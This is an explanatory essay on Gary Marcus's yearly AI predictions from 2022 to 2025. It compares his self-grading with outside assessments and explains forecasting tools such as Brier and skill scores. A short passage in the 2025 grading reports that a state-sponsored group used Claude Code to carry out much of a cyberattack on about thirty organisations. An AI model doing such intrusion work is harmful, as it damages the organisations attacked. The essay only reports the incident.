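# Gary Marcus's yearly AI predictions and how he grades them

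## What the lists are and what it takes to grade a prediction

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, author and entrepreneur, and a prominent critic of generative AI, the software that produces text, images or video. He publishes predictions about AI in his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, and later grades them himself, telling readers how many came true. He has given himself high grades, and outsiders who checked the same lists have not always agreed with them.

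Marcus held the view behind his predictions long before he started the newsletter. He traces some of his objections to his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, including trouble with facts, reasoning and compositionality, the ability to build new meanings out of familiar parts. In 2012 he wrote in *The New Yorker* about deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon, a line he was still showing on his slides in 2023. He argues that more data and computing power make large language models, systems such as ChatGPT that learn from enormous quantities of text, better but not reliable. He also argues that scale alone will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and thinks this will take systems with built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning.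 He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or symbols. He still held this view in December 2026, when he told a conference in Dubai that current systems lack reliability and deep understanding and that AGI will not arrive in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*.

In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that Marcus had published lists of things OpenAI's GPT models got wrong, and later models had quickly fixed most of them. Marcus granted that later models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. This disagreement affects all the later grading, because a new model can pass the old tests but fail some new ones, so each side can find support for its view.

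### The lists, 2022 to 2026

The first list came out on Christmas Day 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and concerned GPT-4, the model that OpenAI would release in March 2023. Marcus, in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, began by guaranteeing that it would blow minds and "totally eclipse" ChatGPT. That was the half that made the headline of The Decoder's *ChatGPT is just a taste of a "monster" GPT-4 says Gary Marcus*. Then came seven "dark predictions", here in shortened form:

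1. GPT-4 would still be reckless and hard to control, and would make stupid errors that nobody could fully predict.
2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would still be unreliable, above all in long and complex scenarios, and nobody could trust it for medical advice.
3. Hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, would still be common and easy to induce.
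4. Developers would still not be able to connect its output reliably to other programs, such as a database or a virtual assistant.
5. By itself it would not be AGI. Without outside aids it would not beat Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, or drive a car reliably.
6. "Alignment" between what people want and what machines do would remain an unsolved problem, and people would find concealed biases in the model within days or months.
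7. Large language models would prove to be at most one part of the route to AGI. Within a decade the field would turn from pure scaling to combining these models with other techniques.

Two years later, Marcus wrote in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that the seven had "largely held true" for every model released in 2024, with number seven pending. He did not grade them individually. In August 2025 he published the list again, replacing "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and changing almost nothing else. He told readers in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5* that he was reusing the list and that he had been "right on the money" the first time.

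At least one reader was less sure, in a comment on Marcus's newsletter that appears to go through the same list. The reader called one claim technically right, but worded so that it could hardly be wrong. They marked the claim about reasoning wrong because the model could answer physics questions and find its way through a maze. On hallucinations, they pointed out that "common" has no definition, then leaned towards "wrong" because the rate had fallen a lot. They marked the claim about connecting to other programs "probably wrong", with a question mark. This is one anonymous comment and doesn't settle anything about GPT-4, but most of its disagreement is over what the words meant.

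Three more lists followed.

| List | Published | Predictions | Where Marcus graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25 December 2022 | 7 | In the post with the 2025 list; again in August 2025 |
| 2024 | Tweet of 10 March 2024, drawing on essays from 2023 and 2024 | 7 | In the post with the 2025 list |
| 2025 | New Year 2025 | 25 | In the post with the 2026 list |
| 2026 | Around New Year 2026 | "Six or seven" | No grade as of November 2026 |

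Marcus's best-known grade is for 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions as correct.

### What a gradable forecast needs

A forecast that somebody can later mark right or wrong has a date, resolution criteria, a probability and a judge.

A prediction without a date can never be shown to be wrong, because it could still come true later. Marcus holds other people to their dates. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Because Musk had given a date, Marcus (2026) could compare the two statements in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* and accuse him of quietly pushing the date back.

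Resolution criteria are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a prediction came true. "Fluent hallucinations will still be common" has none. A version with criteria would name a test, a day and a threshold, such as GPT-4 giving false answers to more than one in ten of a particular set of questions on a given day. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that ends with forecasts for the next twelve months, requires each forecast to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline.

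The probability tells a reader how much the forecaster would stake. It makes it possible to check calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of predictions that come true. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely, about 80% happen. It also allows a numerical grade. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

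Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. If the forecaster makes ten such predictions and nine come true, the average score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. With 60% on each of the ten, the average would be (9 × 0.16 + 0.36) / 10 = 0.18, twice as high, even though a plain tally would still be nine out of ten.

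Nobody can work this out for Marcus's lists, because they contain no probabilities to put into the formula. He sorted his 2025 predictions into high, medium and low confidence tiers, but he didn't attach numbers to them, and "high" might mean 75% or 99%. Readers can still check the order of the tiers, since high-confidence predictions should come true more often than medium ones, and medium more often than low.

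Even an honest judge has discretion when the grades are loosely defined. Daniel Miessler, a technology writer, had an AI system grade his statements about AI since 2016. The first version of his *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* had ten grade categories, and readers noticed that seven of them were "flavors of being right". The current version has five, and an open prediction gets no credit.

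A forecast can have all four of these and still be worth little if what it predicts was going to happen anyway. The right comparison is with the no-change baseline, the score of someone who predicts only that things will stay as they are. That score is high over twelve months because most things don't change in that time. The 2022 list is close to a set of no-change predictions. Its first six items are mostly predictions that a weakness of ChatGPT or its predecessors would persist in GPT-4. Only the seventh predicts a large change in the field, and Marcus left that one pending.

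In Marcus's defense, he wrote the list in response to what he called "tremendous optimism" in much of the AI community, and "no change" is a real forecast when many informed people expect great change. How much credit it deserves depends on the odds those people would have given it at the time, which is another reason to want probabilities.

### How other forecasters keep score

The roboticist Rodney Brooks shares much of Marcus's scepticism and attaches dates to his predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published three tables of predictions, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050. Each entry says "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. When a year passes, Brooks grades the entry himself, colouring it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic,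 and leaves the original wording unchanged. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall.

One of Brooks's predictions shows how hard grading can be. He had said that no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers at places of their choosing in a major US city before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years early. He did not simply mark himself wrong, because that month he had added a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but are not what their promoters promised. Waymo's cars call on remote staff when they get stuck. This is defensible, since in 2018 "driverless" did mean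 that no human would step in. But he added the category seven years after making the prediction, and it works in his favour.

In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks dropped the long tables but kept the January reviews. He also graded seven predictions before their dates had passed, and judged himself right on six. One of the six was that driverless taxis would not be operating in at least fifty large US cities before 2028. He made that test harder by agreeing to count services with remote helpers, but he still expects to be right because Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. The seventh prediction was that tourist flights to the edge of space would happen more than once a week by 2026. He wrote that he had been too optimistic, although at the start of the same passage he counts both of its spaceflight predictions as correct.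 Nineteen predictions remain open.

Many of Brooks's predictions give a "no earlier than" date for an event. These rely on the no-change baseline, since only the event happening early can refute them. If it never happens, the prediction stands. Brooks acknowledges this about his dates for people on Mars, which he now thinks are wildly optimistic but expects to check off as "not wrong".

The State of AI Report, by contrast, mostly forecasts unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing or spending crossing a particular sum. It grades each forecast a year later as a hit, partial or miss, with a one-line justification. For the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, which is 48% on full hits, or 57% if a partial earns half a point. The report notes that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative, so 57% here may reflect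 better judgment than 90% on safer predictions. The partials are the least reliable part of the record, and the report advises readers to treat them with suspicion. The forecasts made in 2025 produced two hits, three misses and five partials, which is 20% on full hits, or 45% with half points for partials.

Both of them grade their own predictions. The programmer and blogger Dan Luu did an outside audit in 2026, checking the record of Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and podcaster more hostile to the AI industry than Marcus. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions that didn't favour right or wrong ones, then read the posts it linked to. He scored only predictions that had already resolved, and excluded any that were unfalsifiable or bound to come true. He found that Zitron had generally been wrong, both in his predictions and in the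 reasoning behind them. Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was a dying company, but its revenue grew 22% that year and again the next. He thought Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini app so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job, but the app reached 750 million. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two more items from the audit. Zitron said the coding company Cursor would not sell for as much as $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion, and he expected the AI bubble to pop no later than the second quarter of 2026.

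A forecaster's grade depends on which predictions are counted. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A hostile Reddit user scored this as a failure because OpenAI had not collapsed. Luu pointed out that the company did raise the money, so the prediction had not failed, but he excluded it anyway as close to a tautology. He argues that a forecaster could make any number of such predictions at 99.99% and get an excellent Brier score that gives no information about the bold claims. Zitron gave no probabilities, so Luu had to infer them from the rhetoric, and he put several of the failed predictions at 99.9999% or above.

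An outside judge has faults too. Luu is clearly impatient with Zitron, he worked alone, and he thinks his post almost certainly contains errors. He would have preferred several people to rate the predictions independently. He corrected one item after a reader showed that it probably concerned a different model. In the online discussions Luu read, the most common defence of Zitron was that critics attack things like his style and never address his points. Other defenders denied that he had ever said the things critics refuted. Luu also notes that Zitron has decided that attaching dates to things is not very useful, and now makes fewer dated predictions.

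In 2022 Luu had done the same for a group of well-known futurists, taking the names from a list on Wikipedia to avoid picking easy targets. One was Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers cite an accuracy of 86%, but Luu graded the same predictions and got 7%.

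## The 2024 list: seven out of seven, or about half

Marcus posted his predictions for 2024 in a tweet on 10 March, when the year was already more than two months old. There were seven:

1. 7-10 GPT-4-level models, meaning language models about as capable as GPT-4
2. No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing GPT-5)
3. Price wars
4. Very little moat for anyone, a moat being a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from catching up
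5. No robust solution to hallucinations
6. Modest lasting corporate adoption
7. Modest profits, split 7-10 ways

Some of this was already visible in March. Two days before the tweet, the programmer Simon Willison had written about new models that could compete with GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Inflection-2.5. Days after the tweet, on GPT-4's first birthday, Marcus wrote in *It's been a big year, GPT-4! Ten birthday observations* that models seemed to be converging at GPT-4's level, that there was "not a huge moat", and that most work on putting them into production was preliminary. He presented these as observations about the present, and only the price wars as something to expect. In April, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, he counted about five to seven recent models on a par with GPT-4. So a good part of the list predicted that things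 would still be this way in December, which is the no-change baseline again.

### Three sets of marks

At the end of 2024, Marcus judged all seven predictions "pretty much right on the money". He added a "possible asterisk" for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had announced o3 in December but had not released it.

His explanations were brief, and two of them were looser than the predictions. He said there were "many" GPT-4-level models, but not whether there were seven to ten. On profits, he wrote that most of the companies had lost money so far and that at least three had ended in quasi-acquisitions. That is worse than he had predicted, but it also means there were no profits to split seven ways.

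Marcus later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people discuss AI risk, to criticise the list. Habryka did so in 2025 by writing out the opposite of each prediction and asking which version fitted events better. The blogger lhl, who thinks many of Marcus's opinions on AI have got "worse and worse", had already graded the first four predictions.

| Prediction | Marcus | Habryka | lhl |
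|---|---|---|---|
| 7-10 GPT-4-level models | Right | 0.35 | 1 |
| No massive advance | Right, possible asterisk | 0 | 0 |
| Price wars | Right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Very little moat | Right | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Right | 1 | – |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Right | 0 | – |
| Modest profits, split 7-10 ways | Right | 0.1 | – |
| Total | 7 of 7 | 3.25 of 7 | 2 of 4 |

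Habryka allowed that someone could argue for 4, or perhaps even 5, though he thought 5 would be "seriously stretching things".

**The number of models.** The opposite of "7-10" is fewer than seven or more than ten. Using estimates of training computation from the research group Epoch AI, Habryka listed twenty models from 2024 trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold he took as a rough stand-in for GPT-4's level. He concluded that Marcus had guessed too low.

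That count is less reliable than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the cut-off is only about half of what GPT-4 needed. Eight of Habryka's twenty models have estimates at least as high as GPT-4's, and eight would be within Marcus's range. A few, including o1 and o3, have no estimate, and o1-mini is probably below even the lower cut-off. But a stricter cut-off would be a bad test too, because developers keep learning to get more ability out of the same computation. It would exclude Claude 3 Opus, which Willison had counted among GPT-4's rivals.

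lhl went by performance and named thirteen models from nine companies, leaving out OpenAI's. Thirteen is also more than ten, but lhl still found the prediction "broadly right". Counting companies instead of models, and adding OpenAI, gives exactly ten. Marcus had not said which he meant.

Both outsiders gave the prediction of **no massive advance** a zero. Habryka called reasoning models the biggest advance since roughly the transformer, the design that today's language models are built on. He also pointed out that the prediction didn't require an advance to reach consumers by December, so o3 counted. lhl cited LiveCodeBench, a programming test on which o1-mini scored 67.2 and a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 32.5. lhl also noted that GPT-4 had launched with room for about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, and that by the end of 2024 Google offered up to two million for free.

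**Price wars and moats.** Habryka gave the price wars prediction a full point but said it was too loosely defined to judge properly. By lhl's figures, a million tokens cost $37.50 when GPT-4 launched and $4.40 with its successor GPT-4o, a fall of 88%. But the most capable models still cost $26 to $30, and lhl saw cut-throat competition only in China and among companies that run open models for customers. On moats, Habryka noted that the same companies had led for years, which is odd if nobody has a lasting advantage. lhl thought many companies could compete, but staying at the front required capital, distribution and "gobs" of computing power.

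Nobody disputed the prediction about hallucinations.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus called Habryka's critique "incredibly uncharitable" and "redolent of motivated reasoning". The zero for "no massive advance" annoyed him most. He wrote that practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent, and that he had taken a risk by saying it was not. He had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick, and nobody had met it.

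He has a good case here. Habryka had told another reader that GPT-5 by the end of 2024 would have been "quite aggressive" as a prediction. A commenter then found a prediction market that in January 2024 had put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before 2025 at 76%. GPT-5 became available to the public on 7 August 2025, according to the resolution of the Metaculus forecasting question *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024). A forecast of 76% that GPT-5 would arrive before 2025 therefore gets a Brier score of 0.76² = 0.58, while a forecast of 30% gets 0.09.

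Marcus deserves slightly less credit for two reasons. The 76% dates from January and the tweet from March, and another commenter remembered that by May the markets' median date had moved to December 2024, which means roughly even odds. Marcus's wording also covered a GPT-5 that arrived and disappointed, so his prediction was safer than a bet against its release.

Marcus conceded that his forecast of 7-10 GPT-4-level models was too low, but said that only about two existed at the time and that the forecast had surprised people. A month after the tweet, he counted five to seven. One commenter suggested that Marcus and Habryka knew different people. By mid-2023, people who followed Nvidia's chip production and the computation behind each model already commonly expected dozens of GPT-4-level models soon, so the forecast looked cautious to Habryka's circle even though it looked bold to Marcus's.

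His other two objections were that trying AI out is not adopting it, and that Habryka had invented his own definition of profits.

### Where the wording decides the grade

Three of Habryka's low marks depend on how one reads the phrases "no massive advance", "modest lasting corporate adoption" and "modest profits". If he had read them as Marcus does and marked all three predictions fully correct, his total would have risen from 3.25 to 6.15. Most of the gap between the two men's totals therefore comes from these phrases.

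Marcus has used "GPT-5" to mean both a product name and a level of ability. He was referring to ability in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o and he wrote in *GPT-4o hot take* that each day without a "GPT-5 level model" from OpenAI or any competitor was evidence of diminishing returns. At the end of the year he wrote that OpenAI had nothing it thought worthy of the GPT-5 label, which makes the grade depend on OpenAI's marketing. In the same post he defined "GPT-5 level", for his 2025 list, as a huge leap "across the board" in the judgment of the community.

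By that definition he may have been right about 2024, since the reasoning models improved most in areas like mathematics and programming. The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* similarly argued that benchmark scores had risen but no model felt significantly smarter than the original GPT-4. By contrast, the blogger Zvi's *GPT-5*, written when that model came out, attributed its modest improvement to the gains o1 and o3 had already made, and quoted an observer who thought OpenAI should have called o3 GPT-5. If OpenAI had done so, the same technology would have counted against Marcus.

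The tweet put "no massive advance" first and GPT-5 in brackets after it, so whether there was a massive advance should probably count more than whether a model was called GPT-5. One commenter argued for half a point because one of the prediction's two parts was right, which would also be defensible. Habryka later agreed that 0.2 was a fine mark.

Another commenter wrote a version of the prediction that would have been clearly correct: in 2024, no company would release a system that larger-scale pretraining had put as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-3. Marcus's argument about scaling was mostly about pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. Newport reports in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that at some point after GPT-4, companies kept scaling up pretraining but gained less and less from it. The commenter added, though, that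 few of the people he knew would have disagreed with his version even in early 2024.

"Modest lasting corporate adoption" can mean modest adoption that lasts, or adoption of which only a modest part lasts. Habryka assumed the first meaning and gave the prediction zero, because every corporation was trying to put AI into its products. He had tested it against what he took to be its opposite, adoption either "very close to zero" or among the fastest of any technology in US history. This isn't really the opposite, since it leaves out everything between modest and record-breaking.

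The evidence on adoption is mixed. Fortune (2024) described large companies that in August could not get their uses of generative AI into production, much as Marcus says. But a commenter cited a survey by the consultancy Bain in which the average number of uses in production doubled between October 2023 and December 2024. That is fast growth, but it doesn't show how many uses companies started with. Nobody could know at the end of 2024 whether the adoption would last, as Habryka admitted, so it was too early to give Marcus a full point, though zero seems too harsh.

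Marcus has the better argument about whose profits count. Habryka included Nvidia, which sells the chips and, he said, was making more profit than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on their operations. But "split 7-10 ways" repeats the number of models given at the top of the list, so the prediction was almost certainly about the companies that make models. A commenter who rejected most of Marcus's other complaints agreed with him on this one.

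That doesn't make the prediction true. The post *The Generative A.I. Grouch*, which calls Marcus's financial figures "bizarre", quotes estimates he gave that OpenAI may have had an operating loss of $5 billion in 2024. A loss of that size would support his scepticism about the business, but it would not be a modest profit.

### Predictions outside the seven

In the same review, Marcus went through about fifteen other predictions, some years old, and judged most of them correct. In December 2022 he had predicted deaths associated with chatbots, and he counted one case in 2023 and apparently another in 2024. He had also predicted that language models would not quickly improve assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, and that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would continue to have trouble with physics.

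For other predictions, Marcus relied on what people in the industry were saying. He considered his prediction that pure scaling would run out of steam confirmed by insiders' comments in late 2024, two of which he quoted in an essay for Fortune (2025). The investor Marc Andreessen had said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", which supports the prediction. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said only that there was a lot of debate about a wall and that some scepticism was healthy. Marcus also listed the spread of the phrases "hitting a wall" and "diminishing returns" in the press, which is evidence of his influence but only weak evidence that he was right.

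He was franker about some misses than the seven out of seven might suggest:

- AI-generated misinformation had spread as he warned, but its effects had been "less than I feared".
- His claim that people would see 2024 as the year of AI disillusionment was "overstated", and he gave himself partial credit. Many people were disappointed, and many others were still enthusiastic.
- His suggestion that OpenAI might come to be seen as the WeWork of AI, after the office-rental company whose valuation collapsed, "has not been confirmed".
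- He was "flat out wrong about investors". He had not been sure that OpenAI would get another big funding round, and it got one at a valuation of more than $150 billion.

The last admission is milder than the forecast he had published that summer. In *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, published in August 2024, Marcus (2024) wrote that he had just predicted a collapse in 2025 but now expected it in "days or weeks", and likely before the end of 2024. One reason he gave for taking this seriously was that all seven of his predictions from March had "held firm". The new forecast failed but isn't part of the score, although it was bolder than most of the seven because it had a deadline and went against what investors were doing with their money.

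## The 2025 list: sixteen out of seventeen

For 2025, Marcus wrote a much longer list. *25 AI Predictions for 2025, from Marcus on AI* contrasts his predictions with Elon Musk's forecast of superhuman AI by around the end of that year. Marcus sorted his list into seventeen high-confidence predictions, six medium-confidence ones and two low-confidence ones.

The seventeen high-confidence predictions, grouped by subject, were:

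- What AI could do (six predictions): There would be no AGI in 2025. No single system would solve more than four of the Marcus-Brundage tasks, ten tasks on which Marcus had just made a bet. Unreliability, hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would each continue. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, would get endless hype but be far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses.
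- Robots and cars (two): Nobody would release a humanoid robot remotely as capable as Rosie, the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*. Truly driverless cars would run only in a modest number of cities.
- Money and work (three): Profits from AI models would be modest or nonexistent. AI would replace few if any radiologists, and less than 10% of the workforce, probably less than 5%.
- Law (three): The US would have very little regulation protecting consumers from generative AI, and much of the world would look to Europe for guidance. AI safety institutes would have little legal authority to stop dangerous models. Copyright lawsuits would continue.
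- Company habits (two): OpenAI would keep previewing products long before they were widely available. Power consumption would rise, and few companies would be open about their own.
- o3 (one): Marcus stood by three predictions he had made an hour before OpenAI demonstrated this model in December 2024.

With medium confidence, he predicted that technical moats would remain elusive, that few companies would adopt o3 widely, and that corporate adoption of AI would stay tentative. He also expected OpenAI's Sora to keep struggling with physics and neurosymbolic AI to become much more prominent, and he said the valuations of major AI companies "could well" start to fall. His two low-confidence predictions were a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important causal role, and another year without a "GPT-5 level" model.

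### The grade and what it leaves out

In December 2025, Marcus wrote that "by my count" sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence predictions had proved correct. He didn't name the one that failed. His summary of the year mentions six of them (AGI, the Marcus-Brundage tasks, profits, reliability, hallucinations and agents), all as correct, so the failed one is presumably among the other eleven. Several of those combine two claims, and a strict judge could fail them on the weaker half. One, for example, predicted that the US would have little regulation, which is easy to show, and that the world would increasingly look to Europe, which is much harder.

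He gave no score for the other eight predictions. He mentioned three of them, on moats, neurosymbolic AI and GPT-5, in passing, each time as a point in his favour. He had labelled his tiers in advance, so he didn't choose the best-scoring predictions afterwards. But readers need grades for all three tiers to see whether the predictions he was more confident about came true more often.

### Checking the high-confidence predictions

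Most of these were correct, some by a wide margin. Five per cent of the US labour force is more than eight million people, and nothing close to that happened in 2025. A reader commented under the list that unemployment on that scale would be "massive in just one year". The prediction about radiologists was aimed at the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had said in 2016 that people should stop training them. Hospitals were still training and employing them nine years later. Waymo's robotaxis were in five US cities in 2025, by Rodney Brooks's count, a modest number by most standards.

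The prediction about humanoid robots was also right, though because it used Rosie as the standard, a company could have sold a useful household robot without refuting it. The actual products were far from that level. Marcus cited "damning" reviews of an early prototype by the technology reviewers Joanna Stern and Marques Brownlee.

Marcus's 2025 prediction about profits was better worded than his 2024 one because it explicitly excluded chip makers. In 2024, he and Oliver Habryka had disagreed over whether Nvidia's profits counted. At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that few AI companies aside from Nvidia were making a profit.

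The prediction about agents is the most impressive of the group, because influential people had forecast the opposite. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, a forecast that opens Cybernetic Forests' *What I Read About AI in 2025* (2025). Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, expected a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, reports that none of this happened. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu. Newport had interviewed Marcus, so he is not a fully independent source. But Radical Ventures, an investment firm with good reason to be optimistic about AI, also concluded that consumer agents didn't yet work reliably enough for everyday use.

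Programming was the exception. Newport writes that no other type of work got an equivalent of Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Marcus had allowed for "very narrow use cases", but programming is a large and well-paid profession, so it is debatable whether it counts as one.

The o3 prediction hardly belongs on a list for 2025. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, Marcus recounts its three parts, which were roughly that the demonstration would amaze people, that they would not get to try the model, and that the model would work on some kinds of problems but not in open-ended domains. The demonstration had settled the first two before the list came out.

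### Grading the other eight

| Prediction | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical moats stay elusive | Medium | Depends on wording |
| Few companies adopt o3 at wide scale | Medium | Depends on wording |
| Corporate adoption stays tentative | Medium | Depends on wording |
| AI valuations start to fall | Medium | Wrong |
| Sora still has trouble with physics | Medium | Right |
| Neurosymbolic AI much more prominent | Medium | Depends on wording |
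| Large AI-assisted cyberattack | Low | Depends on wording |
| No "GPT-5 level" model | Low | Right |

The clearest miss is the prediction about valuations. It looked promising in the spring, when Marcus (2025), in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason*, pointed out that Nvidia had lost a third of its value since January, but the fall didn't last. In December he wrote that valuations "may go up before they fall", and in November 2026 that the bubble "may finally have popped" (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI, which was worth a little over $150 billion when he wrote the list, was worth around $750 billion at its latest funding round as of July 2026, according to DSHR's Blog (2026).

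The words "could well" mean that no outcome can refute the prediction, so it deserves no credit. Marcus had also been expecting a fall for some time. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* quotes him saying that AI "will soon flame out" and, a year earlier, that the field, at least at its valuations then, could come to "a fairly swift end".

Marcus was right that no "GPT-5 level" model would appear, at least by his own definition of a leap across the board. Even GPT-5 struck many observers as a modest improvement. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes Altman's admission that OpenAI "totally screwed up" the release, though a bad launch does not show that a model is weak. This was arguably the boldest technical prediction on the list, but Marcus had put it in his lowest confidence tier, so a scoring rule that used probabilities would give him less credit for it than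 for predicting more copyright lawsuits.

The prediction about Sora was also correct. When OpenAI announced Sora 2 in September 2025, it advertised better physics but acknowledged that the model still made plenty of mistakes.

The other five are harder to grade. Marcus wrote in December that nobody had much of a technical moat and that OpenAI had lost much of its lead. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek came close to the American leaders in 2025. But he had also predicted that some European systems would catch up, and it is hard to name one that did.

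Marcus had expected price and unreliability to discourage companies from using o3. When the model came out, a team from ARC, the puzzle test on which o3 had scored well in the demonstration, tried to run its most powerful setting. According to a statement Marcus quoted, the team used up a budget of more than $50,000 and got results on fewer than half of the tasks. But OpenAI cut o3's price by 80% in June and released GPT-5 two months later, so if few companies adopted o3 widely, price may not have been the reason.

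"Tentative" adoption has no threshold either. It describes most office work in 2025 better than it describes programming.

Marcus predicted that neurosymbolic AI would become "much more prominent". A year later he reported that it was "starting to rise", which is a weaker claim. He could claim more if coding agents count as neurosymbolic. In an online discussion copied on the news site Frontpage, a commenter called logicprog argued that these agents are exactly the kind of system Marcus wants, because a language model proposes solutions while conventional code runs them and checks the results. Under that definition, neurosymbolic AI was one of the year's successes, but the industry achieved this by building on large language models, whose limits Marcus emphasises.

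Whether the cyberattack prediction came true depends on what "large-scale" means. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. Generative AI clearly played an important causal role. The attack was ambitious, but the attackers got into only a small number of their targets and the known damage was not large.

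That makes two right, one wrong and five open to argument. Assuming the sixteen Marcus counts as right are right, his score on the whole list ranges from 18 out of 25 (72%), with none of the five counted as right, to 23 out of 25 (92%), with all of them.

### What "no change" would have scored

Nine of the seventeen high-confidence predictions use the word "continue" in their main claim. In another five, Marcus predicts that something that had not happened by the start of 2025, such as AGI or the mass replacement of workers, would still not happen. He also predicts more hype about agents and humanoid robots, but the part of those two predictions that matters for grading is that an existing weakness would persist. That makes sixteen, leaving only the odd prediction about o3.

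A skill score shows how much a forecaster adds to such a baseline:

skill = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who only matches the baseline has a skill of 0. Marcus's score is 16/17, or 0.94. Suppose, for illustration, that someone who always predicted no change would have got 15 of the 17 right, or 0.88. Marcus's skill is then (0.94 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88) = 0.5, meaning he avoided half of the baseline's errors. His skill would be 0.67 if the no-change forecaster got 14 right, and zero if they got 16.

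With a baseline this high, a single prediction can change the result from respectable to worthless. Marcus didn't say which prediction he missed, so nobody can tell whether the no-change forecaster would have missed it too.

Harder predictions leave more room to show skill. The State of AI Report made ten forecasts in 2025 for the following year. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* quotes an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro that put the expected score at 3.1 out of 10. The forecasts scored 4.5, with half a point for each partial hit. Using the estimate as the baseline gives a skill of (0.45 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.2, so 4.5 out of 10 can reflect more skill than 16 out of 17. But the skill still depends on how the judge grades partial hits, and it falls to −0.16 if only the two full hits count.

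As with the 2022 list, Marcus can reply that not everybody expected "no change". Musk, Altman and Benioff had all expected more from 2025, and he was right to disagree with them. Opinion also moved towards him during the year. By December, "imminent AGI" had gone out of fashion, according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025).

But Musk's date was extreme even among people who expected AGI soon. The best-known forecast of fast progress published that year was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027. Transformer quotes co-author Daniel Kokotajlo saying that their timelines were longer than that even when they published it. Somebody who expected AGI in 2028 could have agreed with nearly everything in Marcus's high-confidence tier, so the tier does little to distinguish his view from theirs.

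Some questions about 2025 could separate them, including a set from the group AI Digest, on benchmark scores and company revenues, that Marcus recommended to his readers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews numerical forecasts of this kind. The median forecast was about right on two tests, of AI research tasks and advanced mathematics, and fairly close on two others. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, it was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters who give a number can learn how far off they were and in which direction, which Marcus could not do with "reasoning flubs will continue".

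### Why "hallucinations will continue" is hard to lose

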